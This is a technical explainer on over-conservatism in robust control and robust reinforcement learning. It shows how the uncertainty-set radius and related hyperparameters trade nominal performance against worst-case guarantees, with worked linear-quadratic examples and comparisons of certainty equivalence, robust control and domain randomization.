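# Over-conservatism in robust control and reinforcement learning: what too much robustness costs and how to set it

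## What does a robustness hyperparameter control, and when is it set too high?

Robust control is control theory for systems whose behaviour the designer knows only approximately. Robust reinforcement learning applies the same idea to policies, which are rules for choosing actions that an algorithm learns from experience or computes from a model. In both fields the designer decides how wrong the model might be, then looks for a controller or policy that performs acceptably across that range of error. A wider range usually reduces performance. Over-conservatism is the performance lost because the range is wider than the real error, or has a different shape.

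Suppose a robot carries boxes along a horizontal rail. Its engineers plan for payloads from 0 to 20 kg, but in service it never carries more than 2 kg. The moving parts weigh 10 kg and the motor can push with 60 newtons, so it can accelerate the robot at 2 m/s² with a 20 kg box (60 divided by 30) and at 5 m/s² with a 2 kg box. If the engineers want one motion plan that works for every payload in their range, they have to cap the acceleration at 2 m/s². Travel time from standstill to standstill varies inversely with the square root of acceleration, so every trip takes about 1.6 times as long as it would under a cap of 5 m/s². The robot never fails, but the 5 m/s² cap would also have worked for every box it carries.

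### From a model to an uncertainty set

The nominal model is the designer's best single estimate of how the system behaves. For the rail robot, it might be a payload of 1 kg. A Markov decision process models step-by-step decisions in which each action leads to a next state with some probability, and its nominal model is usually a table of transition probabilities estimated from past data. Model error, or mismatch, is the actual difference between the nominal model and the true system. Designers rarely know this difference, so they instead assume an uncertainty set, the collection of models that the design must withstand. Many authors call it an "ambiguity set" when its members are probability distributions. The radius is the number that sets how far the uncertainty set extends from the nominal model.

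In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) builds a simple uncertainty set from data. The analyst counts the transitions in a dataset and uses the observed frequencies as the estimate. The set contains every table of probabilities whose entries each lie within a radius ε of that estimate, and the analyst can adjust ε for each transition according to the number of observations. Other measures of distance produce other sets, so a radius of 0.1 means little unless the distance is specified. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and stresses that robust problems with different kinds of set are fundamentally different.

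Write J(π, M) for the cost of running policy π on model M, whether the cost is time, energy or money. Let M₀ be the nominal model and U(r) the uncertainty set of radius r. The two design problems are then:

- Nominal design: choose π to minimise J(π, M₀).
- Worst-case design: choose π to minimise the maximum of J(π, M) over all M in U(r).

Nominal design is also called certainty equivalence, because the designer acts as if the nominal model were exactly right. When r = 0, the two problems coincide. Researchers often describe the worst-case problem as a game in which the designer picks a policy, and then an imaginary adversary, sometimes called "Nature", picks the model in the set that makes the cost highest. (Work on Markov decision processes usually maximises reward where control theory minimises cost, but only the signs differ.) A robustness hyperparameter is any number, chosen before design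 or training, that controls how cautious the result is. In the worst-case problem, it determines how much freedom the adversary has in choosing the model.

The worst-case rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed the maximin principle in the 1940s and 1950s to rank options by their worst outcomes. Control engineers began to account explicitly for model error in the late 1970s, partly because the state-space methods of the previous two decades had often produced controllers that tolerated little of it. Their work led in the 1980s to H-infinity control, which limits the worst-case effect of disturbances and model error on the system. Satia and Lave had studied the worst case for Markov decision processes by 1973, but research became active only in the mid-2000s. Iyengar (2005) proposed a robust form of dynamic programming, the standard step-by-step method for solving these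 problems, for sets of possible transition probabilities with a property called rectangularity. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) treated the same kind of problem and noted that optimal policies may be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which people can seldom estimate accurately. Soon afterwards, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor examined the performance lost by planning for the worst case. To their knowledge, this was the first attempt to address over-conservatism in robust Markov decision processes.

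### Guaranteed cost, realised cost and the oracle

A design's guaranteed cost is its cost under the worst model in the uncertainty set, and its realised cost is its cost on the true system. Researchers usually judge the realised cost against that of the oracle, the best design available to someone who knows the true system. They can't compute the oracle in real deployments, where the true system is unknown, but they can in simulation, where they specify the true system themselves.

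An example from Xu and Mannor has all three. A machine wears out through a series of states. At each stage the operator either replaces it, at a known price, or keeps it running. The running cost rises with wear, and the operator knows it only to within an interval, which widens as the machine wears. A policy based only on the nominal running costs has a total cost of 16.79 if those figures are right, and 29.28 if every running cost is at the top of its interval. The purely worst-case policy costs 18.76 and 25.68 in the same two cases.

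If the nominal figures are right, the worst-case policy has a guaranteed cost of 25.68 but a realised cost of 18.76, while the oracle's cost is 16.79. The operator therefore spends 1.97, or about 12 per cent, more than the oracle. Most of the 8.89 difference between the guaranteed cost and the oracle's cost is never spent.

Now suppose the running costs really are at the top of their intervals. The guaranteed cost is still 25.68, but this is also the realised cost and the oracle's cost, since no policy does better against those prices. The same policy now has no over-conservatism, so a high guaranteed cost is not evidence of excess caution. The guaranteed cost never falls as the radius grows, because the maximum over a larger set is never smaller, and this holds whether the radius is too small or too large.

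Raising a robustness hyperparameter can improve or worsen actual performance. *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) studies predictive control, in which the controller replans at every step over a short horizon, and reports worse performance when the assumed disturbance bound was either below or above the correct value. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) tests policies planned with several "uncertainty budgets" on a version of the gambler's problem, a textbook exercise in which a player bets repeatedly to reach a target sum. The execution probabilities ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and often differed from the one in the planner's model. Policies with budgets of 0.7 and 0.9 were more consistent and kept better success rates when the execution probability was lower than planned, but they might fall short of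 the optimum when the model was accurate. Whether a budget of 0.9 is too high therefore depends on the true system.

Some of the gap between realised cost and the oracle's cost comes from uncertainty rather than over-conservatism. On a trip with no box, someone who knew the rail robot was empty would accelerate at 6 m/s². Engineers who plan for the real range of 0 to 2 kg cap the acceleration at 5 m/s², because they do not know what the next box weighs, and take about 10 per cent longer on that trip. Engineers who plan for 0 to 20 kg take about 73 per cent longer. Only the increase from 10 to 73 per cent is over-conservatism, because only that part would disappear if the uncertainty set matched the real error. A gap can also come from the opposite mistake, when the set leaves out errors that do occur and the policy handles them badly, so a gap alone does not show whether to increase or reduce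 the radius.

A good reason to err toward a larger uncertainty set is that the guarantee holds only if the set contains the true system. When an analyst builds the set from random data, its coverage is the probability that it contains the true system. Grand-Clément notes that the robust policy achieves its worst-case return, or better, with at least that probability. Enlarging a given set cannot lower its coverage, but coverage does not measure the performance lost on the true system.

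### The hyperparameters in use

Few practitioners work with a number called "the radius". Each method has its own, and the table lists the common ones.

| Hyperparameter | Where designers use it | What a larger value enlarges |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty weight | H-infinity control | The model error, at each frequency, that the controller must tolerate |
| Disturbance bound | Robust predictive control | The disturbances the plan must survive, and so the margin it keeps from its limits |
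| Radius | Robust Markov decision processes | The distance between the estimated transition probabilities and those the adversary may choose |
| Randomization range | Simulation training | The spread of masses, frictions and delays that the policy meets in training |
| Adversary strength | Adversarial training | The pushes or perturbations that an opponent may apply during training |
| Pessimism coefficient | Learning from fixed data | The deduction from the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly |

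Domain randomization trains a policy in simulation while varying physical parameters over chosen ranges. These ranges usually aren't an uncertainty set in the strict sense, because the policy minimises its average cost over them instead of facing an adversary, but their width still controls how cautious the policy is. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explains that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe everywhere in the range, and so behave conservatively even on the nominal robot.

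Pessimistic algorithms that learn from fixed data lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. The designer may never write down a set of models, but this pessimism is still closely connected to robustness over such a set. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) derives the uncertainty sets that correspond to several of these algorithms, and relates the ones that subtract an explicit penalty to a "soft" version of the robust Markov decision process. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), the hyperparameter is explicitly the scale of an uncertainty set. In tests from 0.01 to 10 on one dataset from a simulated running robot, larger scales lowered the algorithm's own estimates of future reward, and training stayed stable even at 10. The lower estimates confirm that the hyperparameter controls caution,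 but they don't show that 10 is too cautious. Like the guaranteed cost of 25.68, they are calculated under the algorithm's assumptions, and the score on the true task has to be measured separately.

### Three sources of excess caution

The rail robot's set is too large, and a smaller radius would fix this, at least in principle. Sets that are too large also cause waste outside robotics. In *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026) mention power companies that build infrastructure they do not need and firms that hold too much stock. They add that researchers have worked much harder on making sets large enough than on the danger of making them too large.

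An uncertainty set can also have the wrong shape, which reducing its radius does not fix. Suppose that two errors each vary between −1 and 1 but always cancel, and that performance depends on the size of their sum. A designer who treats them as unrelated gets a square of possible values and prepares for a sum of 2, although the true sum is always 0. The sides of the square are the right length, so shrinking it would exclude errors that really happen, while the worst case would still be a combination that never does. Designers sometimes accept this knowingly because simple shapes are easier to compute with. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) acknowledges that one of its methods, which ignores the correlation between disturbances at successive moments, produces a design that is robust to a larger set of disturbances than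 necessary. Rectangular sets in Markov decision processes raise a similar problem because they let the adversary choose the worst model separately for each state. For simulation, Lee similarly advises randomizing parameters over plausible ranges while respecting the dependencies between them.

The shape of an uncertainty set affects the worst-case loss, even when coverage is the same. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three sets that each contain 85 per cent of the observed outcomes. The set they designed for the decision at hand avoids the directions in which the loss is high, so its worst-case loss is lower than that of the other two.

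Finally, the uncertainty set may be right but the objective too narrow. A designer who minimises only the worst-case cost gives the nominal model no special weight, even when it is probably close to the truth. Xu and Mannor warn that the result can be mediocre under every model in the set. They instead optimise a weighted sum, λ times nominal performance plus (1 − λ) times worst-case performance, and compute the solutions for every λ between 0 and 1, so that the decision maker can see the whole trade-off before choosing λ. In the maintenance example, moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 lowers the cost by 1.97 if the nominal costs are right and raises it by 3.60 in the worst case. The method is efficient when only the rewards or costs are uncertain. When the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the best compromise may depend on the process's whole history, and the problem may become intractable.

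Xu and Mannor's simulations also support some caution. They tested each maintenance policy on 300 random draws of the running costs, with the nominal values as the true averages, so the nominal model was as good as a single estimate can be. Policies near the nominal end were good choices for a decision maker who cared only about the average cost, but they did worse than more robust ones under measures that penalised large deviations heavily. Some policies that look too cautious when judged by average cost were therefore better choices for a risk-averse operator.

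## How much performance is lost when model error is overestimated?

A control problem with one state and one unknown number can be solved exactly, and it shows how the loss grows with the radius. At each step the state x becomes a·x + u + w, where the unknown number a describes how the system behaves on its own, u is the input the controller applies, and w is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If a is above 1, the state drifts away from zero faster and faster unless the controller acts. The controller applies u = k·x with a fixed gain k, and the cost is the long-run average of x² + u². This is the simplest case of linear quadratic control, in which the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic.

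With the controller running, each step multiplies the state by a + k and then adds noise. In the long run the variance V of the state must therefore equal (a + k)²V + 1, so V = 1/(1 − (a + k)²). The average of x² + u² is (1 + k²)V, which gives

J(k, a) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (a + k)²).

The formula holds when a + k lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the variance grows without limit and the cost is infinite. A more negative gain brings a + k closer to zero, so disturbances die out sooner, but it requires larger inputs, and the best gain balances these two effects.

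### What each radius costs

Suppose the nominal value of a is 1.05 and is exactly right. The best gain is then −0.660 and the cost is 1.693, the same as the oracle's. A designer who does not trust the nominal value picks a radius r and designs for every a between 1.05 − r and 1.05 + r. As long as k is above −1.05, the highest value in that interval is the worst because it makes a + k largest. The worst-case design is then the best design for a = 1.05 + r.

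| Radius | Gain | Guaranteed cost | Realised cost | Loss against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.660 | 1.693 | 1.693 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.748 | 1.860 | 1.716 | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | −0.840 | 2.050 | 1.784 | 5.4% |
| 0.4 | −1.036 | 2.502 | 2.074 | 22% |
| 0.6 | −1.050 | 3.285 | 2.103 | 24% |
| 0.8 | −1.050 | 5.840 | 2.103 | 24% |
| 1.0 | none | infinite | – | – |

Up to a radius of 0.4, the loss grows roughly with the square of the radius. The oracle's gain minimises a smooth cost curve, which is flat at its minimum. The radius shifts the gain by a nearly proportional amount, and a shift of size d from the minimum raises the cost roughly in proportion to d². The guaranteed cost has no flat region and rises by 0.17 over the first 0.1 of radius. At a radius of 0.2, it is 21 per cent above the oracle's cost, while the realised cost is only 5.4 per cent above it. Using the guaranteed cost to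 estimate the performance lost would therefore overstate the loss about fourfold.

The loss levels off at a radius of about 0.41, where the gain reaches −1.05. At that gain, a + k is zero on the nominal model, and the controller cancels each disturbance in a single step. A stronger gain would overshoot when a is low, making the bottom of the interval the worst case, so the gain stays at −1.05 as the radius grows. The guaranteed cost keeps rising as 2.1025/(1 − r²), where r is the radius. At a radius of 1, the interval is 2 wide, and no fixed gain can keep a + k strictly between −1 and 1 for every a in it.

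The ceiling of 24 per cent depends on the relative weights on state and input in the cost, and with different weights the same radius on the same dynamics can cause a trivial or a severe loss. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has a scalar example that also uses a = 1.05, but it weights the input 1,000 times as heavily as the state. The oracle therefore uses as little input as it can, and a cautious gain adds a lot to the cost. With these weights, the calculation above gives a 75 per cent increase in realised cost at a radius of 0.1, and a ceiling of nearly ten times the oracle's cost.

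### The opposite mistake

The designer can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a real model error. Suppose the weights on the state and the control input are equal again, and the designer keeps the nominal gain of −0.660 while the true a is higher than 1.05. The next table compares the two mistakes. The middle column shows the loss from guarding against an error that is absent, and the last column shows the loss from ignoring an error of the same size that is present. Each loss is relative to the best controller for the true system.

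| Size of the error | Guarded against but absent | Present but ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| 0.4 | 22% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 24% | over 2,200% |
| 0.65 | 24% | unstable |

Small mistakes in either direction raise the cost by about the same amount, but large ones do not. If the true a is 1.45, the nominal controller has a cost of 3.82, compared with an optimum of 2.50. If a is 1.70, a + k is 1.04 under the nominal controller, so the state grows without limit. The controller designed for a radius of 0.4 still stabilizes that system, with a cost only 16 per cent above the optimum.

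This asymmetry gives designers a good reason to prefer large sets. Suppose that a is either 1.05 or 1.45, and the designer must choose between the nominal controller and the one for a radius of 0.4. The cautious controller's cost is 0.38 higher in the first case and 1.32 lower in the second, so its average cost is lower whenever the probability of 1.45 exceeds about 22 per cent. If the larger value is 1.70 instead, the nominal controller's cost there is infinite, and the cautious controller has the lower average cost at any probability of 1.70 above zero. Real machines shut down or break before their costs become infinite, but the reasoning is similar when a breakdown is very expensive. Overestimating model error is also harder to notice than underestimating it, because a crash is obvious, whereas an operator whose cost is 22 per cent too high every day has no oracle to compare with.

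The same arithmetic supports some caution, but not a great deal. The controller for a radius of 0.1 has a gain of −0.748, so it remains stable for any a from 1.05 up to 1.748, far outside the set it was designed for. At 1.70 its cost is about five times the optimum, which is poor but finite. This controller removes the instability at 1.70 while raising the nominal cost by only 1.3 per cent. Much of the protection in this example comes from the first small step away from the nominal design, and later steps add more and more to the cost until the loss reaches its ceiling.

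### Few samples and many samples

In practice the nominal model usually comes from data, so the size of its error depends on how much data there is. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) measures the loss in this setting. The designer knows the dynamics exactly but not the probability distribution of the disturbances, which include the starting state, the noise acting on the system and the sensor noise. The designer has N independent samples of these disturbances over a fixed number of time steps and assumes only that the distribution has zero mean.

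The nominal distribution puts equal weight on each sample after the sample average is subtracted. The ambiguity set contains every zero-mean distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the nominal one. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The robust controller is designed for the worst case in this set. Like the oracle, it is chosen from the linear controllers that act on current and past measurements.

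The main theorem limits the realised cost of the robust controller:

J(robust) ≤ J(oracle) × (1 + 2ρ̄α²), where ρ̄ = ρ(2β + ρ).

Here β² is the largest variance of the sampled disturbances in any direction, and α² is 1 divided by the smallest true variance in any direction. The bound is therefore weaker when the disturbances are much larger in some directions than in others. If all these variances equal 1, the bound on the loss is 4ρ + 2ρ², which is about 4 per cent at a radius ρ of 0.01, 42 per cent at 0.1 and 600 per cent at 1. The bound grows roughly linearly when the radius is small and roughly quadratically when it is large.

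With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the expected cost depends on the disturbances only through their covariance, the table of their variances and correlations. Any distribution within ρ of the samples has a covariance within ρ̄ of the sample covariance. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, the true covariance is also within ρ̄ of the sample covariance, so every covariance in the set is within 2ρ̄ of the true one. The oracle's controller therefore has a cost of at most J(oracle) × (1 + 2ρ̄α²) under any distribution in the set. The robust controller has the lowest worst-case cost, so this bound also applies to its worst-case cost, and therefore to its realised cost.

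This bound is linear, while the scalar loss was quadratic, because of the last step of the proof. That step bounds the realised cost by bounding the guaranteed cost, which rises in proportion to the radius when the radius is small, even where the realised cost hardly changes. This kind of proof gives an upper bound on the loss but cannot show when the loss is much smaller than that bound.

Martin and Belgioioso then simulated a system with a position and a velocity. The input changes the velocity, and the controller receives only a noisy measurement of the position. The disturbances over five time steps are 14 numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. They varied the radius from 0.0001 to 2 and the number of samples from 50 to 50,000, and repeated everything for 10 independent draws of the data.

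With 50 or 100 samples, the realised cost first fell as the radius grew, so a little robustness helped. A covariance for 14 numbers has 105 separate entries, and 50 samples estimate them poorly. A controller tuned to the estimate also fits its accidental features, for instance by neglecting a disturbance that happened to be small in the sample. Decision theorists call this effect the "optimizer's curse". A small radius weakens it because the adversary can enlarge the neglected disturbance. With much larger samples, the estimate was already good and every increase in the radius raised the realised cost, so over-conservatism began almost immediately with 50,000 samples.

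At large radii, the loss converged to about the same value for every sample size, because the ambiguity set was so wide that the quality of its centre hardly mattered. To benefit from more data, a designer has to shrink the radius as the data accumulate.

The theorem is a weak guide to how much data a designer needs. The number of samples that guarantees a loss of at most ε grows like (1/ε)^d, where d is the length of the list of disturbances. With d = 14, halving the tolerated loss multiplies the required number of samples by about 16,000. The simulations used far fewer samples than the guarantee requires, and Gaussian noise has heavier tails than the theorem allows. The bound still held in the simulations, often when the ambiguity set did not contain the true distribution. For large samples and radii above about 0.01, the measured loss also grew at nearly the bound's rate. Requiring the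 set to contain the true distribution, a condition that can be used to compute a radius, was therefore stricter than necessary for good performance in this example. However, the evidence comes from one small system, and a designer who relies on it gives up the guarantee.

### Why a small radius can be nearly free

The scalar example suggests that a little caution reduces performance only slightly. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove a general version of this for decisions based on samples, such as how much stock to order or how to divide money between investments. Their decision maker chooses x to maximise a reward that is concave in x, meaning it has a single smooth peak. An adversary may change the weights on the samples, but incurs a penalty that grows as the weights move away from equal. A hyperparameter δ divides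 this penalty, so a larger δ makes the adversary stronger, and δ = 0 gives the ordinary design, in which the samples keep equal weights.

For small δ, the adversary can lower the decision maker's objective by at most approximately a constant times δ times the variance of the reward. A slightly robust decision maker therefore does almost the same thing as maximising the average reward minus a small penalty for variance. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, find a similar expansion for a related family of problems and note that the penalty counteracts the optimism of designs that treat the samples as exact.

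Under this penalty, the chosen x moves in proportion to δ. The average reward peaks at the old optimum, so a small move away from it lowers the average only in proportion to δ². The variance was not at its minimum there, because the decision maker had ignored it, so it falls in proportion to δ. With all constants set to 1 and a large sample, δ = 0.1 lowers the average by 0.005 and the variance by 0.2, and δ = 0.01 lowers them by 0.00005 and 0.02. For finite samples, the theorem adds a term of order δ/n to the average, where n is the number of samples. This term can be positive, which is why a robust decision sometimes has a higher average reward than the ordinary one, but it disappears as n grows.

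In the scalar control problem, the counterpart of variance is the sensitivity of the cost J to errors in a, measured by the slope of J with respect to a. At a = 1.05, this slope is 1.56 for the nominal controller. A radius of 0.1 lowers it to 1.14, a reduction of 27 per cent, and raises J by 1.3 per cent. A radius of 0.2 halves the slope and raises J by 5.4 per cent.

Gotoh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used 50 months of returns on 10 industry portfolios, from April 1968 to June 1972, to choose investments for different values of δ. They estimated performance on new data with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws artificial datasets from the original one. They measured performance by the investor's utility, a score that discounts risky gains. At δ = 3 the estimated variance of utility fell by 42 per cent, while its average fell by 0.07 per cent. No value of δ improved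 the average, even though 50 months of data leave great uncertainty about 10 investments. In a second example, a model that classifies breast tumours, δ = 0.2 improved the average score by 1.1 per cent and cut its variance by 33 per cent. At δ = 0.4 the average was back to its original level and the variance was almost 40 per cent lower.

A designer who looked only at average performance would set δ to zero, giving the portfolio no robustness. The common alternative is to choose an uncertainty set with a coverage of 90, 95 or 99 per cent, which for the portfolio corresponds to δ = 55, 58 or 63. Gotoh and colleagues considered values between 2 and 5 reasonable, because beyond 5 each further reduction in variance required a larger drop in average performance. When they tested the decisions on three later periods of 50 months, the portfolios from the high-coverage sets had low variance but gave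 up a substantial amount of average utility.

The theorem covers only small δ and large samples. It gives no threshold for "small", and the decline beyond δ = 5 was observed in one dataset. The theorem also requires a reward that changes smoothly. The rule that performance loss grows with δ² assumes that the reward levels off at the best option, which it does not do when that option lies against a hard limit, such as a motor's maximum force.

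### Certainty equivalence, robust control and domain randomization

Theorists have tested whether a robust controller is the safer default when a system's dynamics are estimated from data, as one might expect if the first step away from the nominal model loses little performance. They used the linear quadratic problem with several states, where the designer estimates both the matrix A, which takes the place of a, and the matrix B, which describes how the inputs act on the states.

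Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proposed a robust method. It fits a model to the outcomes of N experiments, bounds the error of the fit, and then computes a controller that is certain to stabilise every system within those error bounds. They accept some conservatism in exchange for a problem that a computer can solve efficiently. They prove that the relative loss against the oracle is at most

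5 × (ε_A + ε_B‖K‖) × S.

Here ε_A and ε_B are the error bounds for the two matrices, ‖K‖ is the size of the oracle's gain, and S measures how strongly the system under the oracle's control amplifies disturbances. The bound holds when the product, leaving out the factor 5, is at most one fifth. Estimation errors shrink like 1/√N, so the bound on the loss does too. In the paper's simulations, the certainty-equivalent controller often failed to stabilise the system even with plenty of data, whereas the robust method found a stabilising controller from few observations.

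Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) show in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the certainty-equivalent controller's loss is at most a constant times ε², where ε bounds the error in both matrices. This bound falls like 1/N. With a hundred times more data, it shrinks by a factor of 100, while the bound for the robust method shrinks by only a factor of 10. However, the certainty-equivalence bound holds only for much smaller ε than the robust bound does, and its constant grows far more steeply as the system becomes harder to control. Mania, Tu and Recht conclude that certainty equivalence does better once the estimate is accurate, and that robustness matters while the uncertainty is moderate. Dean and colleagues had observed both effects in their experiments.

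One of those experiments shows that performance also depends on the kind of caution used. Dean and colleagues also tested a robust method that guarantees only stability, without trying to limit the worst-case loss. It performed better than their main method when the estimation error was small. Mania and colleagues explain that the stability requirement then no longer restricts the choice of controller, so the method returns the certainty-equivalent one. A safety requirement of this kind does not reduce performance once every sensible design satisfies it.

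The scalar example shows that a bound linear in ε does not imply that a robust controller's loss is linear in ε. Suppose that the estimate of a may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction and that the worst-case designer uses exactly 0.1 as the radius. Certainty equivalence then loses at most 1.4 per cent. The worst-case design loses nothing if the estimate is 0.1 too low, because the top of its interval is then the true value. If the estimate is 0.1 too high, the top of the interval is 1.25 and the loss is 5.4 per cent. When the possible error doubles to 0.2, the largest losses are 5.9 per cent for certainty equivalence and 22 per cent for the worst-case design. Both are about four times as large as before, so both losses are quadratic. The worst-case design loses about four times as much as certainty equivalence because the top of its interval can be twice as far from the true value as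 the estimate is. For an error of 0.1, the linear bound of Dean and colleagues allows a loss of 82 per cent, though their method differs from the exact worst-case design used here.

Fujinami and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for systems with many states. They compared certainty equivalence, robust control and domain randomization, which here means minimising the average cost over models drawn evenly from a region around the estimate. The robust controller used the same region as its uncertainty set. The authors proved new bounds for robust control and domain randomization and took the bound for certainty equivalence from earlier work:

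| Method | Leading term of the bound on the loss | Data needed before the bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Robust control | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/s² |
| Domain randomization | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ × max(‖B‖, 1)¹⁶ |

H measures how much errors in each parameter raise the cost, F measures how much each experiment reveals about the parameters, and d is the number of unknown parameters. The trace, tr, adds up the contributions of all directions of error, while the double bars give a matrix's largest effect in any one direction. ‖P‖ is larger for systems that are harder to control. The last column leaves out factors common to all three methods. In that column, s is the size of a neighbourhood around the true system. For any group of models within this neighbourhood, the best controller for one of them also stabilises the others.

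All three bounds fall as 1/N, but they differ in the constant in front of 1/N and in the amount of data needed before they apply. The constant for certainty equivalence and domain randomization adds up the effects of error over all directions, while the constant for robust control multiplies the largest effect by the number of parameters, d. These constants are similar if the effects are about equal in all directions. If one direction dominates, the constant for robust control is larger by a factor of roughly d, which is 18 for a system with three states and three inputs whose matrices are entirely unknown. The table omits fixed numerical factors, so it would not show a difference like the factor of four in the scalar example.

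The improvement from 1/√N to 1/N comes with a change of objective. The robust controller of Fujinami and colleagues minimises the largest gap, across the models in the set, between its own cost and the best possible cost for that model, whereas the usual robust controller minimises the worst cost. Fujinami and colleagues call this choice nonstandard and adopt it because it simplifies the analysis, but it can also make a large difference to over-conservatism. In the scalar example with equal cost weights and a radius of 0.4, minimising the largest gap leads to a gain of about −0.78 and a realised loss of 2.6 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for minimising the worst cost. The new bound therefore applies to one kind of robust control and does not show that the method of Dean and colleagues achieves the same rate.

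Every entry in the table is an upper bound, so we can't tell from the table which method performs better. A method with a poor bound may just have a loose proof. Earlier work had shown that no method can improve on the leading term for certainty equivalence by more than a constant factor, but nobody has proved a matching lower bound on the loss of robust control. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control's larger constant is real and not an artifact of the proof, and they say that a lower bound is needed to confirm this.

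The amounts of data in the last column are even less reliable as a comparison, because they are sufficient but not necessary. A scalar example in the same paper shows how loose such conditions can be. A general theorem guarantees a neighbourhood of size 2 × 10⁻¹³ around a = 1.05, whereas direct calculation gives 0.75. The example also shows why robust control may need less data. When the objective weights the input 1,000 times as heavily as the state, an estimate of 1.01 gives a certainty-equivalent gain of −0.042. On the true system, a + k is then about 1.008, which is unstable, although the estimate was wrong by only 0.04. A robust controller designed for any set between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes 1.05 keeps the system stable.

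Experiments are better evidence here, and they contradict the last column on how much data domain randomization needs. Fujinami and colleagues fitted models of a three-state system to varying amounts of data and took the median loss over 500 repetitions. Robust control and domain randomization both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, although the bounds predicted that domain randomization would need the most. With more data, domain randomization's loss fell faster than robust control's and eventually matched that of certainty equivalence. On a pendulum, which is nonlinear, domain randomization again did better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce and improved at the same rate afterwards. The pendulum test did not include robust control.

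The three-state system, which Dean and colleagues had used, is slightly unstable, and its cost function weights the input 1,000 times as heavily as the state. The scalar calculations suggest that this is an unusually demanding test for both approaches. With such a heavy input penalty, the nominal controller operates close to instability, which favours robust control when data are scarce. The penalty also increases the performance lost to unnecessary caution, which favours certainty equivalence when data are plentiful. The methods may differ much less on a system with a lower input penalty.

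All three bounds also assume that the true system is linear and that errors come only from limited data. Under those assumptions, the error shrinks as N grows, and so does the performance lost by trusting the estimate. If the model omits part of the system's behavior, more data will not remove the resulting error. Fujinami and colleagues call robustness to such omissions a key reason for domain randomization's success in robotics, but leave a theory of that robustness to future work.

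## Why do controllers designed for large model error become slow or run out of options?

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and corrects it. If the designer's model is wrong about how the system responds, a strong correction can arrive at the wrong moment and make the deviation worse. A designer who expects large model error therefore uses weaker corrections, and the system takes longer to recover from disturbances. Many systems also have hard limits, such as a wall or a maximum motor force. The designer keeps a larger margin from these limits when the assumed error is larger, and if it is large enough, no plan can stay within the remaining space.

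### Sensitivity and the two weights

The scalar example in the previous section had one unknown constant, but model error usually depends on how fast the signals change. Engineers therefore analyse a linear feedback loop one frequency at a time. A disturbance is a sum of sine waves, and a linear system changes each wave's size and timing but not its frequency. At each frequency, a single complex number describes this change, where the magnitude is the amplification and the angle is the shift in timing.

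Write P for the nominal model, C for the controller and L = PC for the effect of one trip around the loop. If a disturbance d adds to the output y, the controller works against the result, so y = d − Ly. Solving for y gives y = Sd, where

S = 1/(1 + L).

The sensitivity S is the share of the disturbance that reaches the output. The complementary sensitivity, T = 1 − S = L/(1 + L), measures how much sensor noise the controller passes on to the output. A strong loop has S near 0 and T near 1, and a weak loop has the reverse. Because S and T add up to 1, no controller can make both small at the same frequency.

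The designer expresses requirements through two weights. The performance weight W1 sets the target |W1 S| < 1, so a W1 of 10 means that less than a tenth of the disturbance may get through. The uncertainty weight W2 is the assumed size of the model error relative to the nominal model. The true system may be P(1 + ΔW2) for any stable perturbation Δ with magnitude up to 1, so a W2 of 0.3 allows an error of up to 30 per cent, at any angle. W2 acts as the radius, with a separate value for each frequency, and usually rises with frequency because models tend to describe slow motion better than fast motion.

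As the error grows, a stable loop first becomes unstable when some sine wave can travel around it and come back unchanged, so that it sustains itself. In symbols, this happens when 1 + (1 + ΔW2)L = 0. The left side factors:

1 + (1 + ΔW2)L = (1 + L)(1 + ΔW2 T).

The first factor is not zero because the nominal loop is stable. The second cannot be zero if |W2 T| is below 1. If |W2 T| is 1 or more at some frequency, some allowed Δ has the size and angle that make ΔW2 T = −1, and the loop becomes unstable. Robust stability therefore requires |W2 T| < 1 at every frequency.

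Robust performance means that the disturbance target also holds for every model in the set. With model error, the sensitivity becomes S/(1 + ΔW2 T). The adversary wants the denominator as small as possible and can reduce its magnitude to 1 − |W2 T|. The target then becomes |W1 S|/(1 − |W2 T|) < 1, which rearranges to

|W1 S| + |W2 T| < 1 at every frequency.

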